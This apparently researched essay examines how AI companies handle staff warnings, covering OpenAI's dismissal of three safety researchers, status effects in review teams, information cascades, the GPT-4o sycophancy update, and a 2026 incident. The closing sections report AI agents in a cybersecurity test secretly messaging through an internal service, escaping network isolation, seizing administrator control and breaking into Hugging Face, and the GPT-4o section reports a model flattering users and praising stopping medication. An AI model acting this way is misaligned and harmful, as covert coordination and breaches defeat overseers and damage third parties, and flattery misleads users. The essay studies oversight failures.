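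The dismissals followed a search for the source of a leak. On 1 September, the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, describes the inquiry. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Security staff found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in their chats on the messaging app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR with its investigation. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

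Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies about their dismissal and published the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, on 8 October. They deny being the source of the leak and say they kept to the company's norms as they understood them. They argue that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was going on. They write that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is" and worry that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

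The researchers say they were given different reasons for their firing. Korbak says that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. The letter says that OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

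OpenAI denies that it punished them for speaking up. In a statement of 9 October, which the Financial Express reproduces, its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They added that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described, and that OpenAI does not dismiss employees for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company also told the US broadcaster NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem was wider than their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman later said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself.

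No one disputes that OpenAI dismissed three people who had pressed for more safety work and whose contributions it praised in its statement, or that it had assigned Korbak to work with METR. Korbak says he also used Signal to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI says it agrees with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, which include keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring and bringing outside assessors into the company.

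The two sides disagree about whether the researchers mishandled confidential information, how clear the rules were, and whether their views played any part in the decision. OpenAI has not published details that would let outsiders check its account. It says it generally keeps employment matters private, as many employers do, so its silence doesn't show which side is right.

Constantin reports that the House Democrats' letter of 29 October asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. It also asked the company to say by 13 November what the three researchers had shared and with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

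### How dismissals could affect people who keep their jobs

Dismissals can discourage people from speaking up even if the employer had good reasons. Colleagues rarely see the evidence from an investigation. They know that three outspoken people suddenly lost their jobs, and they have two conflicting explanations. Someone who gives even modest weight to the researchers' explanation will think raising a concern is riskier than before.

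In the earlier example, the senior engineer expected to gain 30 points by speaking and put the risk of losing the job at 1%. If the dismissals raise that estimate to 4%, the expected loss rises from 10 to 40 points and the engineer keeps quiet, even if the true risk has not changed. But if the fault is so serious that correcting it is worth 200 points instead of 100, the expected gain is 60 points and the engineer still speaks.

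On this reasoning, fear would stop people from reporting small or doubtful faults before it stopped them from reporting obvious disasters. This could still do a lot of damage, because a serious problem may look small or doubtful when someone first notices it. Managers might not notice the missing reports, because staff would still report the most obvious problems.

The explanation staff receive for a dismissal also matters. If they know exactly which rule a colleague broke, those who follow it can feel fairly safe. If they hear only that there was a breach of trust, they may avoid anything that resembles what the colleague did, including conversations the company wants them to have. More detail would reduce this uncertainty but could expose private or confidential information. An employer can avoid some of the problem by setting out in advance how staff may work with outsiders, as the three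 researchers asked OpenAI to do.

Speaking as a group is another way to reduce the risk. According to the letter by Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition calling for AI companies to pace the development of frontier models. A company would find it hard to dismiss so many people at once. But a petition is better suited to a general concern that many people share than to a fault seen by one tester, who may have to speak first and alone.

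Dismissals may make some employees more outspoken, out of anger or loyalty to former colleagues. Public attention could also protect them, because dismissing another safety researcher would now hurt OpenAI more. It isn't obvious in advance whether these effects would outweigh the fear of being dismissed.

The evidence of a chilling effect at OpenAI so far comes mainly from the researchers. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He may be right, but he is a party to the dispute, and the people who contact him may be more worried than most. OpenAI's research leaders, who are the other party, say that critical debates about safety happen every day, but some employees could be debating openly while others stay silent.

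A better test would compare anonymous surveys from before and after the dismissals. An outside body would have to run them, because employees who fear their employer may not admit it in a company survey. Suppose the share of OpenAI's safety staff who said they would report a fault they were unsure of fell from 80% to 60%, while the share at other AI companies fell from 80% to 75%. Something specific to OpenAI would then have to explain about 15 points of the fall.

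The dismissals would still be only one possible explanation, because OpenAI was also dealing with the Hugging Face incident and a pause in work on its most capable models. Comparing groups of staff within the company could help to separate these causes. If the dismissals were responsible, the fall should be largest among staff who work with outside organisations, because Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI dismissed them for that work.

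Counts of conversations with outside assessors would be harder to interpret. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a programme that places assessors from four organisations inside the company. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports one of the conditions that Apollo Research, one of the four, disclosed. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but the condition could still reduce confidential conversations, even if the dismissals had frightened no one.

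The number of concerns that staff raise internally has a similar problem, since it could fall simply because the systems have fewer faults. Reviews of later incidents would be more informative. For each incident, investigators could ask who had noticed a warning sign, whom they had told, and, if they had told no one, why. If the dismissals discouraged staff from speaking up, investigators should find more incidents in which someone noticed a problem and said nothing, and more people who gave the dismissals as their reason.

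## Whose objection is believed

If colleagues can check an objection quickly, for example by running the code, it matters little who raised it. But many objections to AI systems are hard to check before a deadline, so colleagues also judge the person who raised them. They may rely on what they know of the person's past work, or on something cruder, such as a job title.

### How status becomes an expectation of competence

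In 1972, the sociologists Joseph Berger, Bernard Cohen and Morris Zelditch published early work on status characteristics theory. A status characteristic is a trait with at least two states that people value differently, such as senior and junior. It is *specific* if people connect it with ability at particular tasks, as they do with skill in mathematics. It is *diffuse* if people also connect it with general competence, as they often do with gender, race, education or occupation.

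According to the theory, people working together on a problem form expectations, usually unconsciously, about how much each member will contribute. A diffuse characteristic affects these expectations unless something shows that it is irrelevant to the task. A professor of surgery may therefore seem a better judge of a chatbot's privacy faults than a junior lawyer. The lawyer's experience with data protection would narrow the gap if colleagues knew about it, because people combine everything they know about a person into one expectation. Members who the group expects will contribute more then talk more, get better ratings for what they say, and win more disagreements.

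The theory covers groups whose members want to find the right answer and think they should take one another's views into account. This describes many release reviews, but perhaps not a meeting between a red team and a product team that want different outcomes.

A simple equation predicts who yields:

P(stay) = m + q(e_self − e_other).

P(stay) is the probability that a person keeps their first answer after learning that a partner disagrees. The two *e* terms are the expectations for the person and the partner. Each lies between −1 and 1 and depends on which status characteristics the two have and how closely these relate to the task. The constant *m* is the probability of staying when both expectations are equal, and *q* is how strongly a difference between them affects that probability.

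Researchers estimate *m* and *q* in experiments where participants answer a series of two-choice questions, see a partner's answers, and then make a final choice. The researchers lead participants to believe that the partner has higher or lower status, and arrange for the partner to disagree on many questions. *Seeing the Forest Through the Trees* (Thye and Kalkhoff, 2009) lists the estimates from 28 such experiments. Their unweighted averages are about 0.63 for *m* and 0.10 for *q*.

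Suppose a senior engineer and a junior reviewer disagree about whether an AI agent's plan is safe, and their expectations are 0.4 and −0.4. The engineer keeps their view with probability 0.63 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.71, and the reviewer with probability 0.63 − 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.55. The reviewer yields in 45% of disagreements and the engineer in 29%. If they decide independently, both end up holding the engineer's view in 32% of disagreements (0.71 × 0.45) and the reviewer's in 16% (0.55 × 0.29). The engineer's view prevails twice as often, although nothing in the example makes the engineer more likely to be right. In the remaining cases, they still disagree because both stayed or both switched.

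The effect of status varies a lot between experiments, with estimates of *q* ranging from 0.005, at which status hardly matters, to 0.22. At 0.22, the reviewer in the example would yield in 55% of disagreements and the engineer in 19%. Thye and Kalkhoff found that *q* tended to be higher in experiments that introduced participants to each other by video than in the original set-up, and lower in a computerised version. Teams that discuss faults in writing might therefore pay less attention to status, but the versions of the experiment differed in other ways too.

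People in these experiments also learned only that their partner had given a different answer, whereas a reviewer in a real team can show the engineer the dangerous step in the plan. Good evidence should reduce the influence of status, so the equation fits best when an objection depends on judgement or when nobody has time to look at the evidence.

### When work teams recognise expertise

Relying on a person's characteristics to judge their expertise is sensible if those characteristics indicate skill. Bunderson (2003), in *Recognizing and utilizing expertise in work groups*, studied which characteristics people use in self-managed production teams at a large high-technology firm. Some were task-relevant, such as experience and education, and others were social, such as gender and ethnicity.

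Task-relevant characteristics were better predictors of whom members regarded as expert when teams had been together longer and shared decisions widely, while social characteristics were better predictors in newer teams where a few people made the decisions. Teams also performed better when influence followed task-relevant characteristics. This is a correlation, and the causation could partly run the other way, since a team that does well may have more chance to learn who knows what.

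Washington University in St. Louis' *Work groups perform best when expertise is judged from task-relevant cues* (2004) reports that Bunderson found members could gain influence because colleagues saw them as expert or because they held a formal leadership role. Social characteristics had no separate effect once he accounted for perceived expertise. If the same is true of AI teams, a company could make a safety researcher more influential by making their skill visible or by giving them authority.

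An incident team that forms overnight under one commander has both features that were associated with reliance on social characteristics. A standing group that has reviewed many releases together should be better at recognising skill. But reviewers of an AI system may learn less from their time together than production teams do, because production teams can see whether their product works, while reviewers may never learn which objections were right.

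Even task-relevant experience can be a misleading sign of skill. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers who often delegated work to AI agents were no better at supervising one. Experts may also hide their skill. Katherine Phillips and Melissa Thomas-Hunt found that gender expectations interfere with both how people express expertise and how others perceive it, according to Kellogg Insight's *When What You Know Is Not Enough*.

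### Which experts change their minds

Much research on social influence uses students, who may know less about their own abilities than professionals do. For *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues instead recruited 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools to review 47 proposals for medical research that used computational methods.

Each reviewer gave a proposal an overall score from 1 to 8. Most then saw a range of scores that supposedly came from other reviewers, whom the researchers described either as scientists in a similar field or as data scientists. The researchers had invented these scores, making them all higher or all lower than the reviewer's own. Reviewers could then change their own scores. A control group could also do so but saw no other scores. Only the initial scores determined who won the awards.

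Reviewers who saw other scores changed their own in 47% of reviews, nearly always by one point, while nobody in the control group changed a score. The most highly cited tenth of reviewers changed their scores about 24 percentage points less often than the others. Women changed theirs about 13 percentage points more often than men, and the difference was larger in male-dominated subfields.

The reviewers were anonymous, so they had little reason to change a score to please anyone. Men and women had also been about equally confident in their first scores. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that reviewers compared themselves with the other reviewers they imagined, and that stereotypes affected this comparison.

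High-status experts can therefore have more influence on a panel even if nobody knows who they are. Suppose two reviewers disagree, and each can move one point towards the other. If an ordinary reviewer moves half the time and a highly cited one a quarter of the time, their average score shifts by an eighth of a point towards the highly cited reviewer's view. This small shift can matter to a proposal near the cut-off.

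The study can't show whether the highly cited reviewers were right to hold firm, because it had no outside measure of the proposals' quality. As a substitute, the researchers measured how far each score was from the average of the other reviewers' scores. Highly cited reviewers were no closer to the average than others. But an expert who alone notices a serious flaw will also give a score far from the average, so this measure would count some of the best reviews as bad ones.

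Reviewers were also more willing to lower scores than to raise them, lowering 64% of very high scores but raising only 24% of very low ones. If the same is true of people who review AI systems, someone who has seen a serious fault will be harder to persuade than colleagues who approved the system. But the incentives differ, because turning down a small research award has almost no effect on the reviewer, while blocking a product launch can cost a company a great deal.

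The reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals either, so the experiment could not show whether readers believe a high-status author more. Uchida (2025) tested this at an academic conference, with 245 reviewers and 657 papers. Each paper went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Hiding the names significantly reduced the score gaps between students and other authors and between authors from higher- and lower-ranked institutions, but it had no significant effect by gender. Blind and non-blind reviews selected papers of comparable quality, judging by citations and publication five years later.

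This is fairly direct evidence that people judge the same written work differently depending on its author's standing. A fault report is also a written claim, so its author's rank may similarly affect how readers judge it. But a report is much shorter than a paper, and its author's name is harder to hide because readers may need to ask the author questions.

### When a team should defer

It can be right to give way to a colleague who knows more. For a simple yes-or-no question, there is an exact rule for how much each person's opinion should count. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit it to the researchers Nitzan and Paroush. If a person gives the right answer with probability *p*, their vote should have a weight of

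log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The team adds up the weights on each side and chooses the side with the larger total. No other rule is right more often, provided that the members' errors are independent, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and the team knows everyone's accuracy.

In a team with one expert who is right 80% of the time and two generalists who are each right 60% of the time, the expert's weight is log 4, or about 1.39. Each generalist's weight is log 1.5, or about 0.41, which gives the two a combined weight of about 0.81. The expert outweighs them, so the team should follow the expert even when both generalists disagree, and it will then be right 80% of the time.

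With a majority vote, the team is right if the expert and at least one generalist are right (0.8 × 0.84 = 0.672) or if the expert is wrong and both generalists are right (0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072), for a total of 74.4%. If the team always follows a high-status generalist instead, it is right only 60% of the time.

The best choice depends on how good the expert is:

| Expert's accuracy | Follow the expert | Majority vote | Follow the high-status generalist |
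|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 67.2% | 60% |
| 80% | 80% | 74.4% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 79.2% | 60% |

When the two generalists agree with each other and disagree with the expert, the team should side with the expert only if the expert is right more than about 69% of the time. A title such as "safety lead" doesn't show whether a person is that accurate, especially if the question is outside their usual field.

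In practice, a team has to estimate accuracy from past cases, which may be few. If the expert and one generalist have each judged ten cases, the generalist has about a 22% chance of matching or beating the expert's record. Berend and Kontorovich also analyse a cautious rule for short records and find that it can't take full advantage of one highly competent expert.

Identifying the expert is even harder if nobody ever learns the right answers. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models people as judging an expert's competence by how often they expect to agree with that expert. In the example, each generalist would agree with the expert in 56% of cases and with the other generalist in 52%, so they would need a great many cases to notice the difference. If the generalists had the same training and made the same mistakes, they could agree with each other more often than with the expert and conclude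 that the expert was the weak member.

Shared mistakes also change how much weight each opinion should get. If both generalists rely on the same AI-written summary, their agreement may deserve little more weight than one opinion. An expert who also relies on that summary loses some of the advantage over them.

The rule also has to allow for how common faults are. Suppose only 5% of outputs have a fault, and each person is equally accurate on faulty and sound outputs. If all three members of the team object to an output, the chance of a fault rises from 5% to 32%. If the expert objects and both generalists disagree, it rises only to about 9%. That may still justify another check when a missed fault could do serious harm, so a team doesn't have to be convinced by an objection before investigating it.

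### Treating unequal colleagues as equals

Some groups make the opposite mistake and give everyone's opinion the same weight. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, tested pairs of people on a visual task in Denmark, Iran and China. In all three countries, participants gave their own and their partner's opinions nearly equal weight, even when one was clearly better at the task. They still did this when the researchers told them about the gap or paid them to be accurate as a pair.

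This equality bias reduces accuracy when one partner is much better than the other. If a person who is right 80% of the time and one who is right 60% of the time toss a coin whenever they disagree, they will be right 70% of the time, compared with 80% if they always followed the better partner.

*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes an earlier experiment by Bahrami and colleagues in which pairs combined their judgments on a visual task. Pairs with similar ability did better together than their better member did alone, but pairs with very unequal ability did not. *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency* puts the dividing line where the weaker member is 40% as sensitive as the stronger one. Below that, the pair did worse than its better member.

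One explanation is that people share how confident they are but not how reliable their confidence is. A weak observer who thinks the evidence is strong can sound the same as a good observer who has seen something subtle. *Making better decisions in groups* adds that equal weighting may help people avoid conflict or share responsibility for a hard decision.

The results are compatible with status characteristics theory. Status can give a person too much influence when rank and skill differ, and the equality bias can leave a skilled person with too little influence among peers. A company that removed job titles from its review meetings might switch from following the high-status generalist to taking a majority vote. In the example, this would raise its accuracy from 60% to 74.4%, still below the 80% it could reach by recognising the expert. But the visual tasks were short and simple, so they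 are weak evidence of how large the equality bias would be among people reviewing an AI system.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had made the model more sycophantic, meaning that its responses were aimed too much at pleasing users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) relays users' reports that ChatGPT had praised people for stopping their medication.

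During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more answers that score well. The update combined several changes, one of which added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Separate safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, and also covered topics such as suicide and health to some extent. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases specifically tracked sycophancy.

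Experienced model designers at OpenAI also spent time talking to the new model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while. Some of the designers were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, despite good test results. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

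The software developer Simon Willison, quoting OpenAI's account on his blog, thought the biggest mistake was letting the tests overrule the vibe checks (Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). This describes the decision well, but it doesn't show that the testers had low status. OpenAI describes them as experienced experts. The type of evidence might have mattered more than status, since the testers had an impression and the other side had numbers. OpenAI might have overruled even a senior executive with the same vague feeling, or listened to a junior tester who had a chart.

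The distinction affects the remedy. If colleagues doubted the testers themselves, OpenAI could have promoted them or made their past successes better known. If the company doubted impressions as a kind of evidence, a rule allowing an impression to delay a launch until someone had investigated it would have helped more than a promotion.

The testers' warning was also hard to act on because they had not named the fault. Colleagues would have known what to test if they had heard "the model agrees with users who describe delusions", but "slightly off" gave them little guidance. The failure was partly in noticing the fault, as well as in believing an objection. Still, the company could have asked the testers for the conversations that had bothered them and looked for a pattern.

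The weight such a feeling deserves depends on how often testers also have it before sound updates. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy before 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. An update that made them uneasy would then have a 25% chance of a serious fault, compared with 10% for updates overall. That would probably justify a few more days of testing, though perhaps not cancelling the update. OpenAI has not published the real figures, so outsiders can't tell how unusual the testers' unease was.

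The good results from users deserved less weight than they seemed to. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings and then tested it partly on whether users liked it. A model that had learned to flatter users would tend to do well on both. The testers judged it against OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, so their view was more independent of the training, though less precise.

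OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only an impression or an indirect measurement and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, improve its other tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release. It said it would announce even subtle updates and include their known limitations.

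These changes would give testers' impressions more formal standing, but OpenAI would still judge when an impression is serious enough. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them. It also asked who had approved the update, which OpenAI's account does not make clear.

### Domain experts beside AI developers

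The testers in the GPT-4o case were experts in how models should behave. OpenAI later wrote that many people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that this had not been a main focus when it released the update. A psychiatrist might have recognised sooner that some of the answers could reinforce a delusion, but would also have had to persuade people who worked in another field and had encouraging test results.

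The peer-review experiment suggests that experts don't necessarily dismiss other fields. Reviewers changed their scores about equally often whether the other scores seemed to come from life scientists (46.5%) or data scientists (47.2%). Teplitskiy and colleagues think this may be because the proposals plainly needed both kinds of knowledge. They contrast the result with earlier research in which review panel members deferred to the discipline a piece of work came from.

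If AI companies follow the same pattern, a domain expert's influence will depend on how people see an update. They may defer to engineers and those who run the user tests if they see it as a product improvement, but give a clinician's objection more weight if they see it as a change to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The company usually chooses the frame, since it decides which tests to run and whom to invite to the review.

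Domain experts have lower standing in some organisations but not all. In the NHS, the data and AI specialists had lower status than the consultants. Each profession may find it easiest to be heard in organisations that its own members run.

A company could test this by adapting Uchida's design. It could give release managers the same written objection, attributed at random to a psychologist, an engineer or nobody, and ask whether they would delay the launch. If managers delayed more often for the engineer, even when the objection was about mental health, they would be giving the psychologist's expertise too little weight.

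## How a group loses what its members know

A group can miss a fault even if its members are willing to speak up and they judge one another fairly. Each person may know one fact that seems harmless by itself, so nobody thinks to mention it. Or people may give their verdicts in turn, and those who speak later drop their doubts because the earlier speakers sounded satisfied. At OpenAI, some staff knew in May and June 2026 that AI agents were secretly exchanging messages, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not.

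### Hidden profiles

Suppose an online shop is about to release an AI agent that handles refunds, and a tester, an engineer and a support manager review it. All three know that the agent passed its standard tests, that customers liked it in a trial, and that it will save money. Each also knows something the other two don't. The tester has seen the agent resend a refund request when the payment system is slow to answer. The engineer knows that the payment system no longer rejects duplicate requests. The support manager knows that the payment system is slow every Monday morning.

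None of these facts alone is a good reason to delay the release, but together they mean that the shop will pay some customers twice every Monday. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a problem that a group can solve only by pooling facts that each member holds alone. *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) explains that in a typical experiment, the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option, and the facts that only one person knows favour the right one.

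Chance alone makes such problems hard. If each reviewer has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three comes up 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). A fact known to only one reviewer comes up half the time, and all three of these separate facts come up in only 12.5% of meetings (0.5³). Adding a fourth reviewer who knows only the common facts would raise the chance of each common fact coming up to 94%, but not the chance of finding the fault. Even if everyone mentioned 80% of what they knew, all three separate facts would come up in only 51% of meetings, and someone would still have to put them together.

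Zercher and colleagues cite evidence that teams often fail to benefit from what their members separately know, including an early study that the psychologists Stasser and Titus published in 1985. They also cite a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, and a model that Brodbeck and colleagues proposed in 2007 to explain the failures.

According to the model, groups rely too much on the preferences members bring to the meeting. The three reviewers would all arrive in favour of release, so they might agree within a minute and move on to the launch date. Groups also spend too much of their discussion on facts everybody already knows, and people give more weight to information that someone else can confirm. If the tester mentions the repeated requests and nobody else has seen them, the others may nod and forget them.

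This last tendency could make status matter more, because colleagues can't confirm a fact that only one person knows. If the support manager has low status, the others may treat the slow Mondays as a minor complaint.

An AI assistant can help, depending on what it knows. Zercher and colleagues gave a hidden-profile task to 215 people in 81 teams. Teams that used a ChatGPT-based assistant in which the researchers had centralised the relevant knowledge made more accurate decisions than teams without AI. Teams in which the people and the assistant each had an uneven share of the knowledge did no better than teams without AI. Zercher and colleagues attribute this partly to mistrust of the assistant and to poor use of the information it gave.

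The experiment was exploratory, and the successful assistant had an advantage that is hard to reproduce at work. An assistant that reads the documents for a release has only what people have written down. If the shop's reviewers had written only about the test results, the trial and the savings, its recommendation would probably have matched theirs.

### Information cascades

Reviewers can share their verdicts without sharing their evidence. Suppose several reviewers judge a release one after another. Before any testing, the release is as likely to be faulty as sound. Each reviewer has run one private test, which gives the right answer two times in three. They hear the earlier verdicts but not the test results behind them. They all want to be right, and if the evidence is evenly balanced, they go by their own test.

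The first reviewer reports what their test indicated. So does the second, because a result that contradicts the first verdict leaves the evidence balanced. If both approve, the odds that the release is sound are 4 to 1, since each approval doubles them. A third reviewer whose test found a fault should halve those odds to 2 to 1, which still favours approval, so the third reviewer approves whatever their test showed. The fourth can work this out, learns nothing from the third verdict, and approves for the same reason. From then on, reviewers' private doubts don't show in their verdicts, although nobody is timid or careless, and this is called an information cascade.

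The first two reviewers are both right with probability 4/9, both wrong with probability 1/9, and split with probability 4/9. If they split, their verdicts cancel out and the next two start afresh. The chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore

(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5.

Adding more reviewers barely reduces this error rate, because the extra reviewers mostly repeat what they have heard. If they voted separately and the majority decided, each extra pair would reduce it:

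| Number of reviewers | Last speaker is wrong | Majority of separate votes is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 26% |
| 5 | 23% | 21% |
| 9 | 21% | 14% |
| 15 | 20% | 9% |

In this model, speaking in turn does no harm in a review by three people and little harm in a review by five. Cascades are a bigger problem when a release passes through many sign-offs. Fifteen approvals may contain no more evidence than the first two, even though they look like thorough checking.

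A cascade is also easy to break. If the third reviewer says "I'd approve, but my own test failed", the fourth can take that failure into account. A reviewer with better evidence can break it too. After two approvals, someone whose tests are right more than 80% of the time should go by their own result, and colleagues who know how accurate those tests are should give that person's decision more weight.

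Real reviewers don't follow the model exactly. In Teplitskiy and colleagues' experiment, many reviewers kept their own scores after seeing other people's. Reviewers who trust themselves too much may be wrong more often, but they help later speakers by revealing what they really think. Deference to senior colleagues would hide what reviewers think, and if the first speaker has high status, one approval may be enough to start a cascade.

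### Should junior members speak first?

One way to stop junior members copying a senior colleague is to let them speak first. Suppose a senior reviewer's tests are right 75% of the time and two juniors' tests are each right two-thirds of the time. As before, everyone hears only verdicts, and the release is equally likely to be faulty or sound. If the senior speaks first, each junior should follow, because the senior's evidence is stronger than their own. The team is then right 75% of the time, the same as the senior alone.

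If the juniors speak first, both report their own results. When they agree, their combined evidence is stronger than the senior's, and the senior should follow them. When they disagree, the senior decides. The team is then right 78% of the time (4/9 + 4/9 × 3/4). The gain is small, but it takes only the senior's time.

When a team has several juniors, having them speak before the senior can still lose some of what they know, because juniors who speak in turn can start a cascade among themselves. With four juniors speaking before the senior, the team is right 79% of the time. If all five write down their verdicts separately and the team weights them by accuracy, it is right 81% of the time.

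It makes no difference whether the senior speaks first if the senior is so much better than the juniors that the team should follow the senior anyway, like the expert in the earlier voting example. Hearing the juniors first could even do harm if the senior then gave way to them.

Having juniors speak first also fails when they care mainly about looking competent. Suppose 90% of releases are sound. A junior whose test finds a fault should still think there is an 82% chance that this release is sound, because the test is often wrong. A junior who wants to be proved right will therefore say "sound" whatever the test shows. Speaking first doesn't change this, because the pressure comes from the shared expectation that the release is sound, not from the senior's opinion. But an 18% chance of a fault may be worth investigating, so the chair would do better to ask what the test showed than whether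 the release is sound.

Letting juniors speak first doesn't help if they already know what the senior thinks. For example, if a manager has announced the launch date by email, the juniors in effect have heard the manager's view before anyone speaks in the meeting.

These calculations are for ideal reviewers with known accuracy, so they don't show how large the effects are in real teams. They also don't cover a fault that nobody mentions in any meeting, which is closer to what happened at OpenAI.

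### What OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were mostly working on ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without access to the open internet. But from May, agents in training and testing left notes for one another in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied their software packages.

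Some of the early activity went unnoticed. *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Straits Times article carrying Reuters reporting, describes evidence that agents had used two hijacked Hugging Face accounts to probe Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, the independent researcher who found the evidence, called it a missed chance to prevent the July break-in. An OpenAI spokesman said OpenAI had already disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the new findings.

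In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that around 26 May "an internal team" saw an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not name the team or say what its members thought they were looking at.

On 27 June, a security tool alerted staff to an agent scanning the internal network for openings. The responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run. They found that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the company did not need to stop the run.

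Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory crashed it. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service and created an unauthorised user. They took Artifactory offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know that the message board existed, or understand what the agents' communication meant. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, later wrote in a post quoted by WIRED that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point".

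The rebuild deleted the messages, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as a side effect. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), however, reports that OpenAI "cleared the message board", which could suggest that the responders knew about it. It also reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later the agents had a new message board and access to the internet.

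OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried that its data might have been affected. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not learn of its own agents' role until about a week after the break-in.

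On 19 July, another security alert led OpenAI's staff to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and that its own investigation had turned up OpenAI's Artifactory address. Each company had part of the information, and they found the connection soon after comparing details. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement the following day.

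### Why the early signs did not lead to action

The incident resembles a hidden profile, because different people knew different things. The team in May and the responders in June knew about the message board. The leaders in July knew that the agents' activity had led to a serious compromise of Artifactory, but not that the agents had been coordinating. If they had known both facts, they might have hesitated to restart the tests after two days.

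The OpenAI case differs from a pure hidden profile, in which each clue looks harmless. The June responders already knew that agents were exchanging messages and finding routes through the network, and they still let the run continue. The company therefore failed both to pool facts across groups and to act on worrying facts that one group already had. The failure could also have been a cascade if the June decision had reassured the July responders, but OpenAI does not describe this.

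OpenAI's two accounts of the failure differ slightly. In the technical report, OpenAI says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the shorter article, published the same day, it says they "should have", and that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

Status may have played a part. Junior staff might have seen the message board and felt unable to trouble an executive, or their managers might have dismissed what they said. OpenAI had reportedly dismissed staff concerns before. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reprints the New York Times report, later cited by the House Democrats, on the two employees who warned executives about poor monitoring. Times reporters saw the messages. An OpenAI spokesman told the Times that the company takes security concerns seriously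 and has internal channels for reporting them.

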